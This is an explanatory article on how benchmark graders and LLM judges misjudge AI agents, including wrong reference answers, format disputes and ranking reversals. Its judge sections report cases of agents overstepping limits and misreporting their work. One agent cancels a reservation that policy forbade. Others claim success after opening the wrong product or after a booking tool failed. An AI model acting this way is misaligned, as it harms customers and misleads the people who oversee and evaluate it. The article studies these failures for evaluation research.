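But much of the gap between 35% and 97% is not grading error. On 78 of the 94 tasks, the language model found no answer in LAMBDA's output before the first request. In some of these, LAMBDA had not yet worked one out. When asked for the event rate of a Poisson distribution, it loaded the data, showed a few rows and asked which column to use, so a grader would have been right to fail that response. After the first request, it calculated the right value, 4.4, but added three numbered suggestions, which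 left the program with nine candidate numbers. It replied with just "4.4" only after the second request.

The study is also limited to one system and one kind of answer, and its only annotator was not blinded. The language model grader came from the same company as the models inside LAMBDA.

Another weakness of the human labels is that they record whether an answer agrees with the reference, not whether it is right. One question asks for the p-value of a hypothesis that better drone blades pass inspection 3% more often than standard ones. LAMBDA got 0.006 from a one-sided test, while the reference is 0.012, from a two-sided test. Zheng and Hsu call LAMBDA's choice an error but also "statistically defensible". Both graders and the annotator marked the answer as a mismatch, so it does not count against the 97%, even if a statistician would have accepted it.

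### When the reference is wrong

If the reference answer is wrong, even a perfect matching rule will reject every correct answer and accept any answer that contains the same mistake.

Benchmarks of database queries give the clearest evidence, because an expert can run the reference query and see what it does. In *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used an AI agent to flag suspicious examples and then checked its reasons by hand. They found faults in 263 of 498 examples (52.8%) in BIRD Mini-Dev, an official subset of BIRD, and in 76 of the 121 examples with public reference queries (62.8%) in Spider 2.0-Snow, the version of Spider 2.0 hosted on Snowflake. In the kindergarten example, which is from BIRD, the writer took "K-12" to mean grades 1 through 12.

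Those percentages include ambiguous questions, and a faulty example does not always change a verdict. To measure the effect, Jin, Zhu and colleagues corrected 48 of 100 sampled BIRD examples and ran 16 query-writing systems on both versions. On average, 16.4 verdicts per system changed from fail to pass and 8.0 from pass to fail. The corrections also reworded 19 of the questions, so some of these changes reflect clearer questions rather than better grading.

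One system, CHESS, originally failed 38 of the 100 examples. Twelve of those failures became passes on examples where only the reference query had changed, and in 11 of the 12, CHESS's original query already agreed with the corrected reference. Wrong references alone therefore explain at least 11 of the 38 failures, or 29%.

On two questions, the person who wrote the reference queries forgot to remove duplicates before counting. As a result, the grader wrongly failed CHESS, which correctly removed them, and wrongly passed another system, SFT CodeS-15B, which also left them in.

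#### A stricter comparison can make things worse

BIRD's official grader runs the agent's query and the reference query on one test database and checks whether they return the same rows. Two different queries can return the same rows by chance. In *SPOTIT*, Klopfenstein, He and colleagues (2025) built a tool that searches for another small database on which the two queries return different results. If it finds one, it marks the agent's query as incorrect.

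This is clearly a better test of whether two queries are equivalent. It lowered the score of CSC-32B, the top system tested, from 71.3% to 57.8%, because 207 of its queries had passed the official test without being equivalent to the reference. That could suggest the official score was 13.5 points too high.

Klopfenstein and colleagues then examined a random sample of 50 such differences. The reference query was mainly at fault in 32 of them and CSC-32B's query in 13, while the question was ambiguous in the other 5. One question asks for the youngest patient with an abnormal level of a certain protein. The reference query was meant to exclude two codes for normal results, but it excludes only one because of a mistake in its syntax. It happened to return the same birthday as CSC-32B's query on the official database, so the loose comparison had hidden the error.

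If the sample is typical, about 130 of the 207 newly failed queries failed mainly because of the reference. Some of these queries may also have had faults, but most of the drop is not evidence that CSC-32B was wrong. The stricter rule caught some false positives but probably created more false negatives.

Agreement among independent systems can point to a bad reference. Klopfenstein and colleagues found 36 questions on which all ten systems they tested wrote queries that passed the official test but differed from the reference. The reference was faulty in 31 of these, the question was ambiguous in 3, and the systems were wrong in only 2. *Power Systems Agent Benchmark* (2026), which tests agents on electrical engineering, reports a similar discovery. Its builders had checked their grader against a solver derived from the same code, so the agreement between the two hid an error in the physics.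 The error emerged when the grader failed three agents that had used the correct physics.

Wrong references cannot always be corrected. In one ELT-Bench column that is supposed to mark posts by "the most influential user", the reference fits only users with a reputation score of exactly 995, who rank 306th. Zanoli and colleagues had three engineers write their own queries for the 30 columns with wrong references. Pairs of engineers agreed on an average of 57.8% of the columns, so the corrected benchmark leaves out all 30.

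Coding benchmarks use hidden tests instead of a reference answer. OpenAI's July 2026 audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro are broken, some because their tests reject working code and others because their tests accept incomplete fixes.

### Is a right answer in the wrong format a failure?

People who build benchmarks disagree about this, and the answer can change a false negative into a correct verdict.

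One view is that following instructions is part of the task. GAIA's instructions specify exactly how to write the final answer, and agents that do not comply fail. A program that needs a number as input cannot use a paragraph, however accurate. Strict formats also help prevent undeserved passes, since an agent that has to put one answer on one line cannot list every candidate.

The opposing view is that grading on format hides the ability the benchmark is supposed to measure. Someone who wants to know whether an agent can calculate growth rates learns little from a zero given for writing 0.0441. Exact match scored InstructGPT far below an older system that people judged less accurate. Zanoli and colleagues add that rigid rules push developers to make their agents guess at formatting conventions instead of improving their logic.

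Much of the disagreement disappears once we know whether the task specified the format. Dong and colleagues argue that a grader should check exactly what the task asks for. On that principle, an agent deserves to fail if it ignores a stated unit, but not if it breaks an unstated rule. Many of the documented rejections are for breaking unstated rules. For example, the growth-rate column did not specify percentages. Jin, Zhu and colleagues found seven Spider 2.0-Snow questions that an agent fails unless it deletes quotation marks from the data, although this requirement does not appear in the questions. Passing those questions shows only that an agent guessed the convention or had seen it before.

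Ambiguous questions are harder to settle. Zanoli and colleagues left the 32 ambiguous column descriptions unchanged in their corrected benchmark because agents need to be able to deal with unclear requirements. For example, one column should contain the number of matches a football team won "in the 2010 season". The agent counted wins in the 2009/2010 season, but the reference uses 2010/2011. Comparing the two answers does not measure how well the agent handles ambiguity, because a good analyst would ask which season was meant or state the assumption, and neither would earn credit.

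When the task does state the format, whether to accept a correct answer in the wrong format depends on what the score is for. The questions that LAMBDA answered often ended with an instruction such as "Please round to the nearest hundredth". LAMBDA passed 16% of the tasks when graded on its first response, and 46% when it could be asked up to twice for a bare number. The lower figure is more useful to someone who will feed the first response straight into another program, and the higher one to an analyst who will read the output and can ask again, though the extra turns also gave LAMBDA more time to work.

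## Do language-model judges grade better than fixed rules?

Many of the rejected answers in the previous section were right but had an unexpected form, and Zheng and Hsu found that a language model can usually recognize those. Whether a language model grades better than fixed rules overall depends on the task. Recent models agree with people about as often as people agree with each other when comparing an agent's final answer with a reference answer. They still make many mistakes when they read a whole trajectory and decide, with no reference, whether the agent succeeded, though these are mostly different from the mistakes fixed rules make.

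### Comparing an answer with a reference

Humanity's Last Exam is a collection of very difficult academic questions, some of which need free-text answers. In *Candidate supply and answer selection shape the value of LLM judging*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) used a DeepSeek model to decide whether each free-text answer was equivalent to the reference. One author checked 127 answers by hand, set aside three as too ambiguous to label, and agreed with the judge on 120 of the other 124 (96.8%). With a sample this small, the true figure could be anywhere from about 92% to 99%. The judge also labeled 195 of 200 specially constructed answers correctly.

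Judges do similarly well on LongMemEval and LoCoMo, two benchmarks that ask about details from old conversations. *LazyMem* (2026) reports that its judge agreed with the majority of human annotators on 97.4% of 1,300 LongMemEval labels and 92.2% of 3,768 LoCoMo labels. These annotators could see the judge's decision, which may have made them more likely to agree with it.

In *Why Calibrated BM25 Filtering Barely Reduced Context on LongMemEval* (Knight, Serpedin and Kurban, 2026), OpenAI's gpt-6.1-terra graded 877 answers, and two people re-graded a random sample of 100 without seeing its verdicts. The two people initially agreed with each other on 89 of 96 answers (92.7%). After discussing their differences, they agreed with the model on 92 of 99 clear cases (92.9%).

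The judge made few errors, and in six of the seven disagreements it was more lenient than the human reviewers. The reviewers also checked some cases that Knight and colleagues had picked deliberately, which brought the total to 14 disagreements. Five of those concerned a single question, on which the judge passed replies that the reviewers failed. In each reply, the answering model wrote that it had found nothing relevant in the old conversations, then gave general advice that happened to include the reference answer.

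The judge was arguably following its instructions. *Event-Centric Memory with Query-Aware Graph Augmentation for Long-Term Conversational Agents* (2026) reproduces LongMemEval's standard prompt, which includes the instruction to "answer yes if the response contains the correct answer". This is a substring rule that also accepts paraphrases. A more capable judge would follow it more closely, so switching to one would not remove this kind of false positive.

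A better model does help with other errors. In the same study, the much smaller Qwen3-14B had originally graded its own answers, apparently too harshly. When gpt-6.1-terra re-graded them, 94 verdicts changed, 84 of them from "wrong" to "right".

### What should the judge do with extra text?

Other teams give their judges different instructions on this point. The paper on event-centric memory uses a stricter prompt for LoCoMo than for LongMemEval, and fails LoCoMo answers that are too vague or contain "unsupported information". *TrawMem* (2026) similarly rejects contradictions, unsupported additions and answers that omit a central item. *Relevance Is Not Sufficiency* (2026) uses a much more lenient prompt, which instructs the judge to be generous and notes that the answer may be much longer than the reference. Under this prompt, an answer is correct "as long as it touches on the same topic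 as the gold answer".

The shampoo answers would get different grades under these instructions. The reply listing all four order dates includes the right one, so it passes under LongMemEval's wording and probably under the generous prompt. TrawMem's rule should reject it because the reference supports only one of the dates. Read literally, the generous prompt would even pass some plainly wrong answers. If the question is which restaurant a user liked, an answer naming the wrong restaurant would pass because it still touches on the same topic.

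The strict instruction can also make TrawMem's judge fail a right answer that includes an extra correct detail. The judge is given only the question, the reference and the answer, so it can check whether the detail appears in the reference but cannot look up whether it is true. TimeWarp's forbidden phrases carried the same risk.

Rambling answers are hard to grade, even for people. *Same Outputs, Different Scores* (2026) examined judges on benchmarks with images, where the judge had to label what each reply had settled on. On a set of medical questions, the judge's agreement with a person had a Cohen's kappa of 0.84, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Nearly all the disagreements were about whether a rambling reply had chosen no option or several, and merging those two labels raised kappa to 0.95. A pass/fail grader can avoid this problem by failing both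 kinds of reply.

### Judging a trajectory without a reference

Without a reference answer, a judge has to work out for itself what a correct result looks like. Ji and colleagues tested how well a DeepSeek model could do this on multiple-choice questions. Another copy of the model answered each question many times, and the judge ranked eight of its written explanations without seeing the chosen options or the answer key. The judge usually ranked correct explanations above wrong ones on questions the model often answered correctly, but it ranked the wrong ones higher more often than not on questions the model almost never got right. Judges may therefore be least reliable on very hard tasks, where false positives also distort scores most.

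AgentRewardBench, by Lù and colleagues, is the most detailed comparison of language-model judges and fixed rules for grading web agents. It has 1,302 trajectories from four agents on five benchmarks. For each trajectory, six experts recorded whether the agent succeeded, caused side effects or got stuck in a loop. Lù and colleagues kept 196 trajectories for development and tested 12 judges on the other 1,106, which included 295 true successes. The best judge was GPT-4o, which read the agent's actions and reasoning and a text description of the final web page.

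The table compares it with the benchmarks' official rules. The ratio is the reported number of successes divided by the true number, which equals recall divided by precision.

| Benchmark (true successes) | Rules: precision | Rules: recall | Rules: ratio | GPT-4o: precision | GPT-4o: recall | GPT-4o: ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena (119) | 79.0% | 53.8% | 0.68 | 70.2% | 89.1% | 1.27 |
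| VisualWebArena (79) | 85.2% | 58.2% | 0.68 | 63.0% | 86.1% | 1.37 |
| WorkArena (37) | 100% | 91.9% | 0.92 | 94.6% | 94.6% | 1.00 |
| WorkArena++ (52) | 83.3% | 38.5% | 0.46 | 63.0% | 55.8% | 0.89 |
| AssistantBench (8) | 25.0% | 12.5% | 0.50 | 77.8% | 87.5% | 1.13 |
| All (295) | 83.8% | 55.9% | 0.67 | 69.8% | 83.1% | 1.19 |

Fixed rules undercount successes, while the language-model judge overcounts them. The true success rate is 26.7%, but the rules give 17.8% and the judge gives 31.7%, about 1.2 times the true rate.

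The bottom row pools all the trajectories, so benchmarks with more trajectories have more weight. A plain average of the five precision figures would nearly eliminate the rules' advantage, giving 74.5% for the rules and 73.7% for the judge. The pooled figures are the better guide because a plain average gives AssistantBench as much weight as each of the others, even though the rules passed only four trajectories there, one of them correctly.

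Replacing the rules with the judge barely changed the total number of errors, but it mostly exchanged wrongful failures for wrongful passes. The rules made 162 errors, wrongly passing 32 trajectories and wrongly failing 130. The judge made 156, wrongly passing 106 and wrongly failing 50.

Whether the judge or the fixed rules make fewer errors depends on how good the agents are, as with a looser matching rule. The judge has a lower false negative rate than the rules (17% versus 44%) but a higher false positive rate (13% versus 4%). If those rates stayed the same, the judge would make fewer errors than the rules only when agents solve more than about a quarter of the tasks. The agents in AgentRewardBench solved close to that share.

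The errors also have different causes, and the fixed rules err by being too literal. When an agent was asked which national park is closest to Maine's largest city, the WebArena rule failed it for answering in a full sentence instead of writing only "Acadia National Park".

The judge tends to accept the agent's account of what it did. One agent was asked to open the product in the second row and second column. It opened a product in the first row but wrote that it had found the right one, and a judge that could not see the screen marked the task as successful. Another task was to buy the cheapest cereal with a cartoon character on the box. The agent stopped after adding the cereal to the cart, but the judge recorded a purchase. Giving the judge more evidence did not reliably improve its precision. GPT-4o mini had a precision of 64.5% with a screenshot of the final page, and 62.1% when it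 was also given the text description.

The two graders also made one error in common. On WebArena, both scored an agent built on Qwen2.5-VL above one built on GPT-4o, although the experts put the GPT-4o agent nine points ahead. (The judge was GPT-4o as well, so it was not favoring its own model here.)

### Does a more precise judge give a better score?

In *An Illusion of Progress?*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025) designed WebJudge to rely less on the agent's own account. A model lists the task's requirements, selects the relevant screenshots, and then uses those screenshots and the list of actions to decide whether the agent completed the task. WebJudge leaves out the agent's final message because Xue and colleagues found that these messages often contain false claims.

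The first test of WebJudge covered six agents attempting 300 tasks on live websites, with at least two people labeling every run. WebJudge agreed with the human labels 83.6% of the time when it used GPT-4o and 85.7% when it used o4-mini, a reasoning model. It overstated the success rates of all six agents with GPT-4o and understated them with o4-mini.

Xue and colleagues then ran WebJudge on the AgentRewardBench trajectories. The last column shows the difference between the agents' success rates according to each grader and according to the experts, averaged over the agents on WebArena, VisualWebArena and WorkArena++.

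| Grader | Precision | Average gap to human success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Official rules | 83.8% | 9.8 points |
| GPT-4o judge from AgentRewardBench | 69.8% | 8.1 points |
| WebJudge with GPT-4o | 73.7% | 5.9 points |
| WebJudge-7B, a cheaper version | 75.7% | 6.0 points |
| WebJudge with o4-mini | 82.0% | 10.5 points |

WebJudge with o4-mini is nearly as precise as the official rules, but it achieves this by rejecting many true successes, so its success rates are the furthest from the experts'. For the Claude 3.7 Sonnet agent on WebArena, the experts counted 55.1% of runs as successes, while WebJudge reported 52.6% with GPT-4o and 33.3% with o4-mini. The o4-mini version would be a good choice for selecting training examples, where a false pass does the most harm. The less precise GPT-4o version is better for estimating a success rate.

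Newer judge models also differ in how strictly they grade. *Foundations of Proactive Agents* (2026) used Qwen 3.8-27B and Gemini 3.8 Flash to score the same 2,070 trajectories with the same prompts. Their completion scores had a correlation of 0.89, so the two models ranked the trajectories in roughly the same order, but Qwen's average score was 0.179 and Gemini's was 0.345. Success rates from different judges are therefore hard to compare, even when the prompts are the same.

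### A consistent judge can be consistently wrong

Developers often check a judge by running it twice, but Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, shows that this check can reveal little. Im ran 2,160 customer-service conversations on the airline and retail tasks of τ²-bench. The benchmark's grader compared the final database and the agent's actions with a reference. A judge, GPT-4.1 mini, graded each conversation twice, using the text and the agent's tool calls but no reference.

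The judge gave the same verdict both times in 98.2% of conversations but agreed with the benchmark's grader in only 56.2%. It passed 929 of the 1,007 conversations that the benchmark's grader failed.

Running the judge a second time, like taking a vote among copies of one model, can reveal random variation but not a systematic mistake. This judge also passed about 96% of all conversations, so two runs would often agree by chance. A judge that passed 96% at random would give the same verdict in both runs about 92% of the time.

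To check the graders, Im and a colleague labeled 120 of the conversations without seeing any grader's verdict. Weighted to represent the full set, their labels imply that the agents handled about 57% of the requests correctly. The benchmark's grader would report 53%, and the judge 95%. The judge passed about 92% of the requests that the agents handled incorrectly. With errors that large, a real difference of 20 points between two agents would shrink to about one point in the judge's scores.

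GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger model, was more accurate but still wrongly passed 13.1% of the conversations and wrongly failed 13.2%. Because these errors nearly cancel out, the overall success rate calculated from its verdicts would have been almost exactly right, even though more than a quarter of the verdicts were wrong.

### Why judges miss unwanted actions

In one of Im's conversations, a customer asked to cancel a reservation that the airline's policy did not allow the agent to cancel. The agent canceled it anyway, the conversation ended politely, and the judge passed it. In 19% of the airline conversations without extra safeguards, the agent changed the database when it should have made no changes.

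The sample that Im and the colleague labeled had 11 such forbidden changes. The table shows how several graders handled them. The judges read the full conversations. The write check is a simple program that compares whether the task calls for any change to the database with whether the agent made one.

| Grader | Agreement with people on whether the agent handled the request correctly | Forbidden changes passed (of 11) | Fully correct conversations failed (of 55) |
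|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 60.4% | 10 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, with the policy document | 61.5% | 11 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 73.7% | 6 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, with the policy document | 58.0% | 0 | 40 |
| Write check | 76.6% | 0 | 2 |
| Benchmark's own grader | 81.8% | 0 | 9 |

The write check has a perfect record in the third column by definition, because Im counted a change as forbidden only if the task called for no changes. A fairer test is the 53 conversations in which the agent made any wrong decision about changing data, including making a change with the wrong content. The write check caught 24 of these, GPT-5.6 Sol without the policy caught 34, and the benchmark's own grader caught 40.

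Judges miss unwanted actions partly because they usually have to decide whether the agent reached the goal, and an unwanted action often doesn't prevent that. For example, a customer who asked for a cancellation may get it even if the agent also does something unwanted. Judging only the goal is like scoring a list on recall alone, which ignores extra items. Comparing the final database with a reference shows any unexpected change, including one that nobody thought to forbid.

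The judge also needs to know which actions were forbidden, but the table suggests that knowing the policy is not enough. The policy document made almost no difference to GPT-4.1 mini. It led GPT-5.6 Sol to catch every forbidden change, but also to mark 40 of 55 conversations as failures when the agent had done everything right.

Lù and colleagues had a similar result when they asked judges directly whether the agent had taken unnecessary actions that could have side effects. The experts found such actions in 72 of the 1,106 trajectories. The GPT-4o judge flagged 66 of the 72, along with nearly 800 others. Claude 3.7 Sonnet flagged about 180, but these included only 25 of the 72. The question may partly explain these results, since almost any stray click could count as such an action. In both studies, though, the judge became stricter without becoming much better at telling good runs from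 bad ones.

### Failed runs that read well

An agent can also fail and then describe the result as a success. In one τ-bench run, the booking tool returned an error because the payment amount did not add up, and the agent told the customer the flight was booked. A judge with general grading instructions passed the run. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (Quinn, Dylan and colleagues, 2026) calls this over-crediting and tries to reduce it by rewriting the judge's instructions.

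The RubricForge method starts with general instructions for the judge and a set of runs with known outcomes. The judge grades some of the runs. A language model then reads the runs the judge got wrong, together with their true outcomes, and proposes new instructions. RubricForge keeps the version whose grades best match a separate set of known outcomes. On τ-bench, this produced five criteria, one of which requires the agent to complete the request with the customer's explicit confirmation.

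The new instructions improved the judge only slightly. Of 62 new runs, 52 were failures. The judge wrongly passed nine of those failures with the general instructions and six with the new ones, which is a third fewer, although the paper describes it as about half. Only three verdicts changed, which could easily be chance. On WebShop, a benchmark of online shopping tasks, false passes fell from 23 to 22 out of 47.

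The judge, a small model called Qwen2.5-7B, also performed poorly under both sets of instructions, recognizing only two of the ten true successes. With the general instructions it passed 11 runs, close to the true total of ten, but only two of those 11 were real successes. Failing every run would have produced more correct verdicts than the judge did with either set of instructions. The study shows how badly a small judge can do, but it is weak evidence about whether the method would help a stronger one.

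Quinn and colleagues argue that false passes matter more than overall agreement, because a false pass can put a broken agent into use while a false fail only leads to another attempt. That is a good reason to prefer a strict judge when deciding whether to release an agent, but not when measuring a success rate, where a false fail distorts the result as much as a false pass.

#### Do judges favor longer work?

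Quinn and colleagues' results do not show that judges of whole trajectories favor long ones, although earlier studies they cite found that judges prefer wordy, confident answers. With the general instructions, the judge wrongly passed five of the 18 failures among the shortest trajectories and none of the 17 among the longest. Long trajectories may fail in more obvious ways, for example through repeated errors.

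Long runs can still make a judge less accurate. Xue and colleagues found that two older judging methods agreed with people less often as runs by OpenAI's web agent, Operator, got longer. One method gave the judge every screenshot, which was too much for it to process, and the other gave it only the last screenshot. WebJudge selects the relevant screenshots, and its agreement with people stayed fairly high even for runs of 80 steps.

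These results don't show whether judges prefer longer final answers. The LongMemEval replies that passed by accident were long enough to contain the reference answer, but the judge's instructions are enough to explain why they passed. One could test for a length preference directly by adding harmless text to a set of answers and having the judge grade both versions.

### How often do people agree?

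Human graders also disagree with each other, which limits how closely any grader can match their labels. The table shows how often two people grading separately reached the same verdict.

| Question | Agreement between two people |
|---|---|
| Is this LongMemEval answer correct? | 92.7% |
| Did this web agent succeed on its WebArena task? | 89.3% |
| Did the τ²-bench agent handle the request correctly? | 84.2% |
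| Did it make the right decision about changing data? | 75.0% |
| Did it follow the company's policy? | 65.0% |

The judge has reached the human level on LongMemEval but not on WebArena. The GPT-4o judge matched the experts on about 81% of WebArena trajectories and the official rules matched them on about 77%, while a second expert agreed with the first on 89.3% of one agent's runs. A grader could also exceed the human agreement rate. The labels people settle on after discussing their differences are probably better than either person's first attempt, and a good grader could match those labels more often than a single annotator would.

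On τ²-bench, the benchmark's own grader matched the final human labels on whether the agent handled the request correctly in 81.8% of conversations. The two human labelers agreed with each other only slightly more often, in 84.2%, so a language-model judge would have little room to do better.

Policy compliance is the hardest of these questions for both human annotators and automated graders. Im and the second annotator agreed on only 74.2% of the conversations, even after they met and narrowed the criterion to the final outcome. A grader that always answered "compliant" would have matched the annotators' final labels 69% of the time, and none of the four graders in Im's main comparison did better, including the judge that was given the policy.

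## How far do scores and rankings move when the rule changes?

People mostly use benchmark scores to compare agents, so a grader that often makes mistakes may still be good enough if it ranks the agents correctly. This depends less on how many mistakes it makes than on whether it makes them equally often for every agent.

### When a ranking survives grader error

If a grader has the same false positive rate $\alpha$ and false negative rate $\beta$ for two agents, it only shrinks the gap between their scores, multiplying it by $1-\alpha-\beta$. For example, with $\alpha = 0.02$ and $\beta = 0.10$, true success rates of 50% and 45% become reported rates of 46% and 41.6%.

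If the rates differ between the agents, it is easier to work with each score's error, $e = m - s = (1-s)\alpha - s\beta$. If agent A truly solves more tasks than agent B, the reported gap is the true gap plus $e_A - e_B$, so B overtakes A when

$$e_B - e_A > s_A - s_B$$

Take a terse agent and a verbose one. The verbose agent's long answers are more likely to contain the reference, whether or not the agent solved the task, so a lenient rule might have these error rates:

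| Agent | True rate | α | β | Correct passes per 100 tasks | Wrong passes per 100 tasks | Reported rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terse | 50% | 2% | 10% | 45 | 1 | 46% |
| Verbose | 45% | 15% | 5% | 42.75 | 8.25 | 51% |

The grader understates the terse agent's score by 4 points and overstates the verbose agent's by 6. This 10-point difference in errors is larger than the terse agent's true lead of 5 points, so the ranking reverses. Much less error would be enough to erase the lead. With the other rates unchanged, the two agents tie once the verbose agent's false positive rate reaches about 6%.

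Making each agent's score more accurate can make the comparison between agents worse, because even large errors cancel out if they are equal. Wang, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Same Executions, Different Gaps*, found this with two web agents, one built on Qwen2.5-VL and one on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They treated the benchmarks' own verdicts as the truth. An LLM judge scored the Qwen agent 6.5 points too low and the Claude agent 5.8 points too low, so its estimate of Claude's lead was off by only 0.7 points. When they corrected each agent's score separately, using labeled examples, the errors shrank to 1.5 points too low for Qwen and 5.4 too high for Claude, but the estimated lead was then off by 6.9 points.

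### Two reversals on the same outputs

Matching rules have reversed the rankings of real agents as well as the imaginary terse and verbose ones. In *Elicitation or Expansion?* (2026), Kim, Seo and colleagues ran agents 128 times on each of 300 questions from HotpotQA, a benchmark whose questions require facts from more than one passage. Under exact match, an agent using Qwen3-32B had a lower success rate than the same agent using Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model from the same family.

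The larger model often wrote a sentence where the reference was a word or two. When asked which of two bands formed first, it answered "Marcy Playground was formed first." The reference was "Marcy Playground", so the answer failed exact match. The model also lost credit for "The player is a right-back for Liverpool", where the reference was "right-back".

Kim and colleagues replaced exact match with a rule that accepts an answer only if it contains the reference and an LLM judge confirms that it is correct. Qwen3-32B came out ahead under this rule. The judge should catch answers that deny the reference or list it among other options, which a substring rule would accept. But the new rule can still reject a paraphrase. If the reference for a novelist's nationality is "Argentine", for example, the rule rejects "from Argentina".

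The other reversal came from AppWorld, where agents write code to operate simulated apps. Its original rule failed an agent that had made every required change but also submitted an answer that the task had not asked for. Under that rule, GPT-OSS-120B ranked below the smaller GPT-OSS-20B on 168 tasks. The larger model ranked first after Kim and colleagues accepted such attempts if every check on the apps' state passed, no error occurred, and the unrequested answer was the only fault.

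The revised AppWorld rule only loosens the original, so GPT-OSS-120B must have gained more passes from the change than the agent that had ranked first. This means it had lost more passes under the original rule by giving answers that weren't requested. Here over-generation put the better agent in second place instead of helping it.

The paper gives the order of the models under each rule but not their scores, so the models that swapped places could have had nearly equal scores. Kim and colleagues call the original HotpotQA order "counterintuitive", but choosing a rule because it restores the expected order would be circular. The answers that exact match rejected are better evidence for changing the rule, because all five that the paper prints are plainly right. However, five selected examples are not enough to establish how often exact match rejected each model's correct answers.

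Kim and colleagues reached similar main conclusions under the strict and revised rules. Their paper studies programs that automatically improve the software around a model. They first selected the improved versions using the strict rules, then repeated the selection using the revised ones.

### Some benchmarks move much more than others

Masters, Liu and Albrecht (2026), in *Rollout Cards*, re-graded saved outputs from six benchmarks under scoring rules that people already use.

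| Benchmark | What differed between the rules | Largest difference |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (short programs) | The scoring program | 0.6 points |
| GPQA (science questions) | How the program finds the answer | 1.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Whether a missing code change counts as a failure | 2.3, in the gap between two agents |
| BrowseComp | Fixed rules or LLM judges | 4.2 |
| τ-bench | Checking the final database or the agent's tool calls | 16.9 |
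| MLE-Bench | Beating the median competitor or winning a gold medal | 20.9 |

On τ-bench, the choice of rule also reversed the order of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

The MLE-Bench figure is the largest but has little to do with grading error. The same submissions score 34.2% if they only have to beat the median and 13.3% if they have to win gold. Both scores are correct for the threshold they use, and they mislead only if someone compares one agent's above-median score with another's gold score.

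Masters and colleagues conclude that scores become more sensitive to the rule as tasks become more complex. That is plausible, since a long run gives a grader more to check or ignore, but six benchmarks are weak evidence for a trend, especially when the rule changes differ so much in kind. BrowseComp, with its short answers, is a useful middle case. Four graders disagreed on only 274 of 5,064 answers (5.4%), yet their scores ranged over 4.2 points. The graders must therefore have split the same way on most of the disputed answers, with the lenient ones passing them and the strict ones failing them.

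### A lead can shrink while the order holds

A changed rule can also remove most of an agent's lead without altering the ranking, which is harder to notice than a reversal. Wang and colleagues studied this on 300 AgentRewardBench tasks with runs by both the Qwen and Claude agents. They asked LLM judges one of two questions about each run: whether the agent had probably succeeded, or whether the record supported the conclusion that it had. The runs and evidence were the same for both questions.

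| Judge | Screenshots | Claude's lead, "probably succeeded" | Claude's lead, "record supports it" | Reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astra | Final one | 8.3 points | 1.3 | 7.0 (3.7 to 10.5) |
| Astra | Up to three | 7.0 | 3.3 | 3.7 (0.5 to 7.0) |
| Sonnet 4.5 | Final one | 6.0 | 4.8 | 1.2 (−2.3 to 4.8) |
| Sonnet 4.5 | Up to three | 7.2 | 3.8 | 3.3 (0.2 to 6.7) |
| Kimi K2.5 | Final one | 9.5 | 7.5 | 2.0 (−1.2 to 5.3) |

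Claude stayed ahead in every row, but its lead shrank by five sixths when Astra was the judge and saw a single screenshot. The effect was smaller with the other judges, and two of the five intervals include zero.

A further test with three possible verdicts suggests why. Astra found clear evidence of success in 14.3% of Claude's runs and 13.0% of Qwen's, but could not decide on 23.2% of Claude's runs and 12.7% of Qwen's. A judge that must choose the likelier outcome will pass some of these undecided runs, while a judge that requires evidence of success will fail them all. Because Claude had more undecided runs, the stricter rule would tend to lower its score more.

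Missing evidence can also make one agent appear better than another. One task was to buy a "Development Laptop (PC)", which the shop's confirmation called a "Dell XPS 13". The judge was asked to choose the likelier outcome. It missed that both names meant the same product, so it decided that Qwen had bought the wrong one and passed only Claude. It passed both agents when Wang and colleagues added the product page, which connects the two names.

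The standard used to decide which answers are correct matters at least as much as the question put to the judge. Claude led by 10.67 points (32 of the 300 tasks) under the experts' labels, but by 0.67 points (two tasks) under the benchmarks' own rules. Claude ranked first either way, but a developer deciding whether the Claude agent was worth a higher price could reasonably reach opposite conclusions from the two figures.

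### Runs that never reached the grader

A score can also be wrong because the grader never ran. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (Liu, 2026) found this on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), a Princeton project that publishes its agents' trajectories. HAL had run nine models on τ-bench's airline tasks with two agent designs. Tool-Calling was written for this benchmark, while Generalist is meant to work on many. On the 41 tasks whose reference solution reads or changes the database, Generalist scored 13 points lower than Tool-Calling. A reader could easily have concluded that a general design lowers accuracy.

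τ-bench grades a conversation only when it formally ends. That happens when the agent transfers the customer to a human or the simulated customer replies with a stop signal. Generalist often sent a closing message and exited, so no stop signal arrived, the grader did not run, and HAL stored the attempt as a failure. The grader had scored 98% of Tool-Calling's conversations and only 51% of Generalist's.

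Liu replayed the agents' saved actions and applied τ-bench's own rule to the missing conversations. Generalist's success rate rose from 0.30 to 0.43 and Tool-Calling's barely changed, which left the two agents tied. By that rule, the missing grades had given Generalist a false negative rate of about 30% (0.13 out of 0.43), while Tool-Calling's was close to zero. A difference in $\beta$ this large can distort a comparison even if the matching rule is perfect.

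The corrected score of 0.43 still has the weaknesses of that rule. Most of the gain came from tasks that require no change to the database, which τ-bench passes whenever the agent leaves the data unchanged. Both designs benefit from this, so it does not favor Generalist, but a pass on such a task is weak evidence of how well the agent served the customer. On tasks that do require a change, Generalist rose from 0.28 to 0.33. The agent had made the required change in all 23 of the newly passed conversations on these tasks.

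The missing grades may also explain why some models on HAL scored below an agent that does nothing. An ungraded conversation counts as a failure, even if the agent correctly changed nothing. Once the grader scores every conversation, DeepSeek R1 with Generalist rises from 0.10 to 0.24 on the 41 tasks. Its original score had looked like the result of granting requests it should have refused.

Re-grading 27 runs of the two designs reversed the order of 48 of the 351 pairs of runs, or 14%. Generalist still trailed Tool-Calling for seven of the nine models, down from eight, but usually by much less. With o4-mini, for example, Generalist rose from 0.18 to 0.38, against 0.41 for Tool-Calling.

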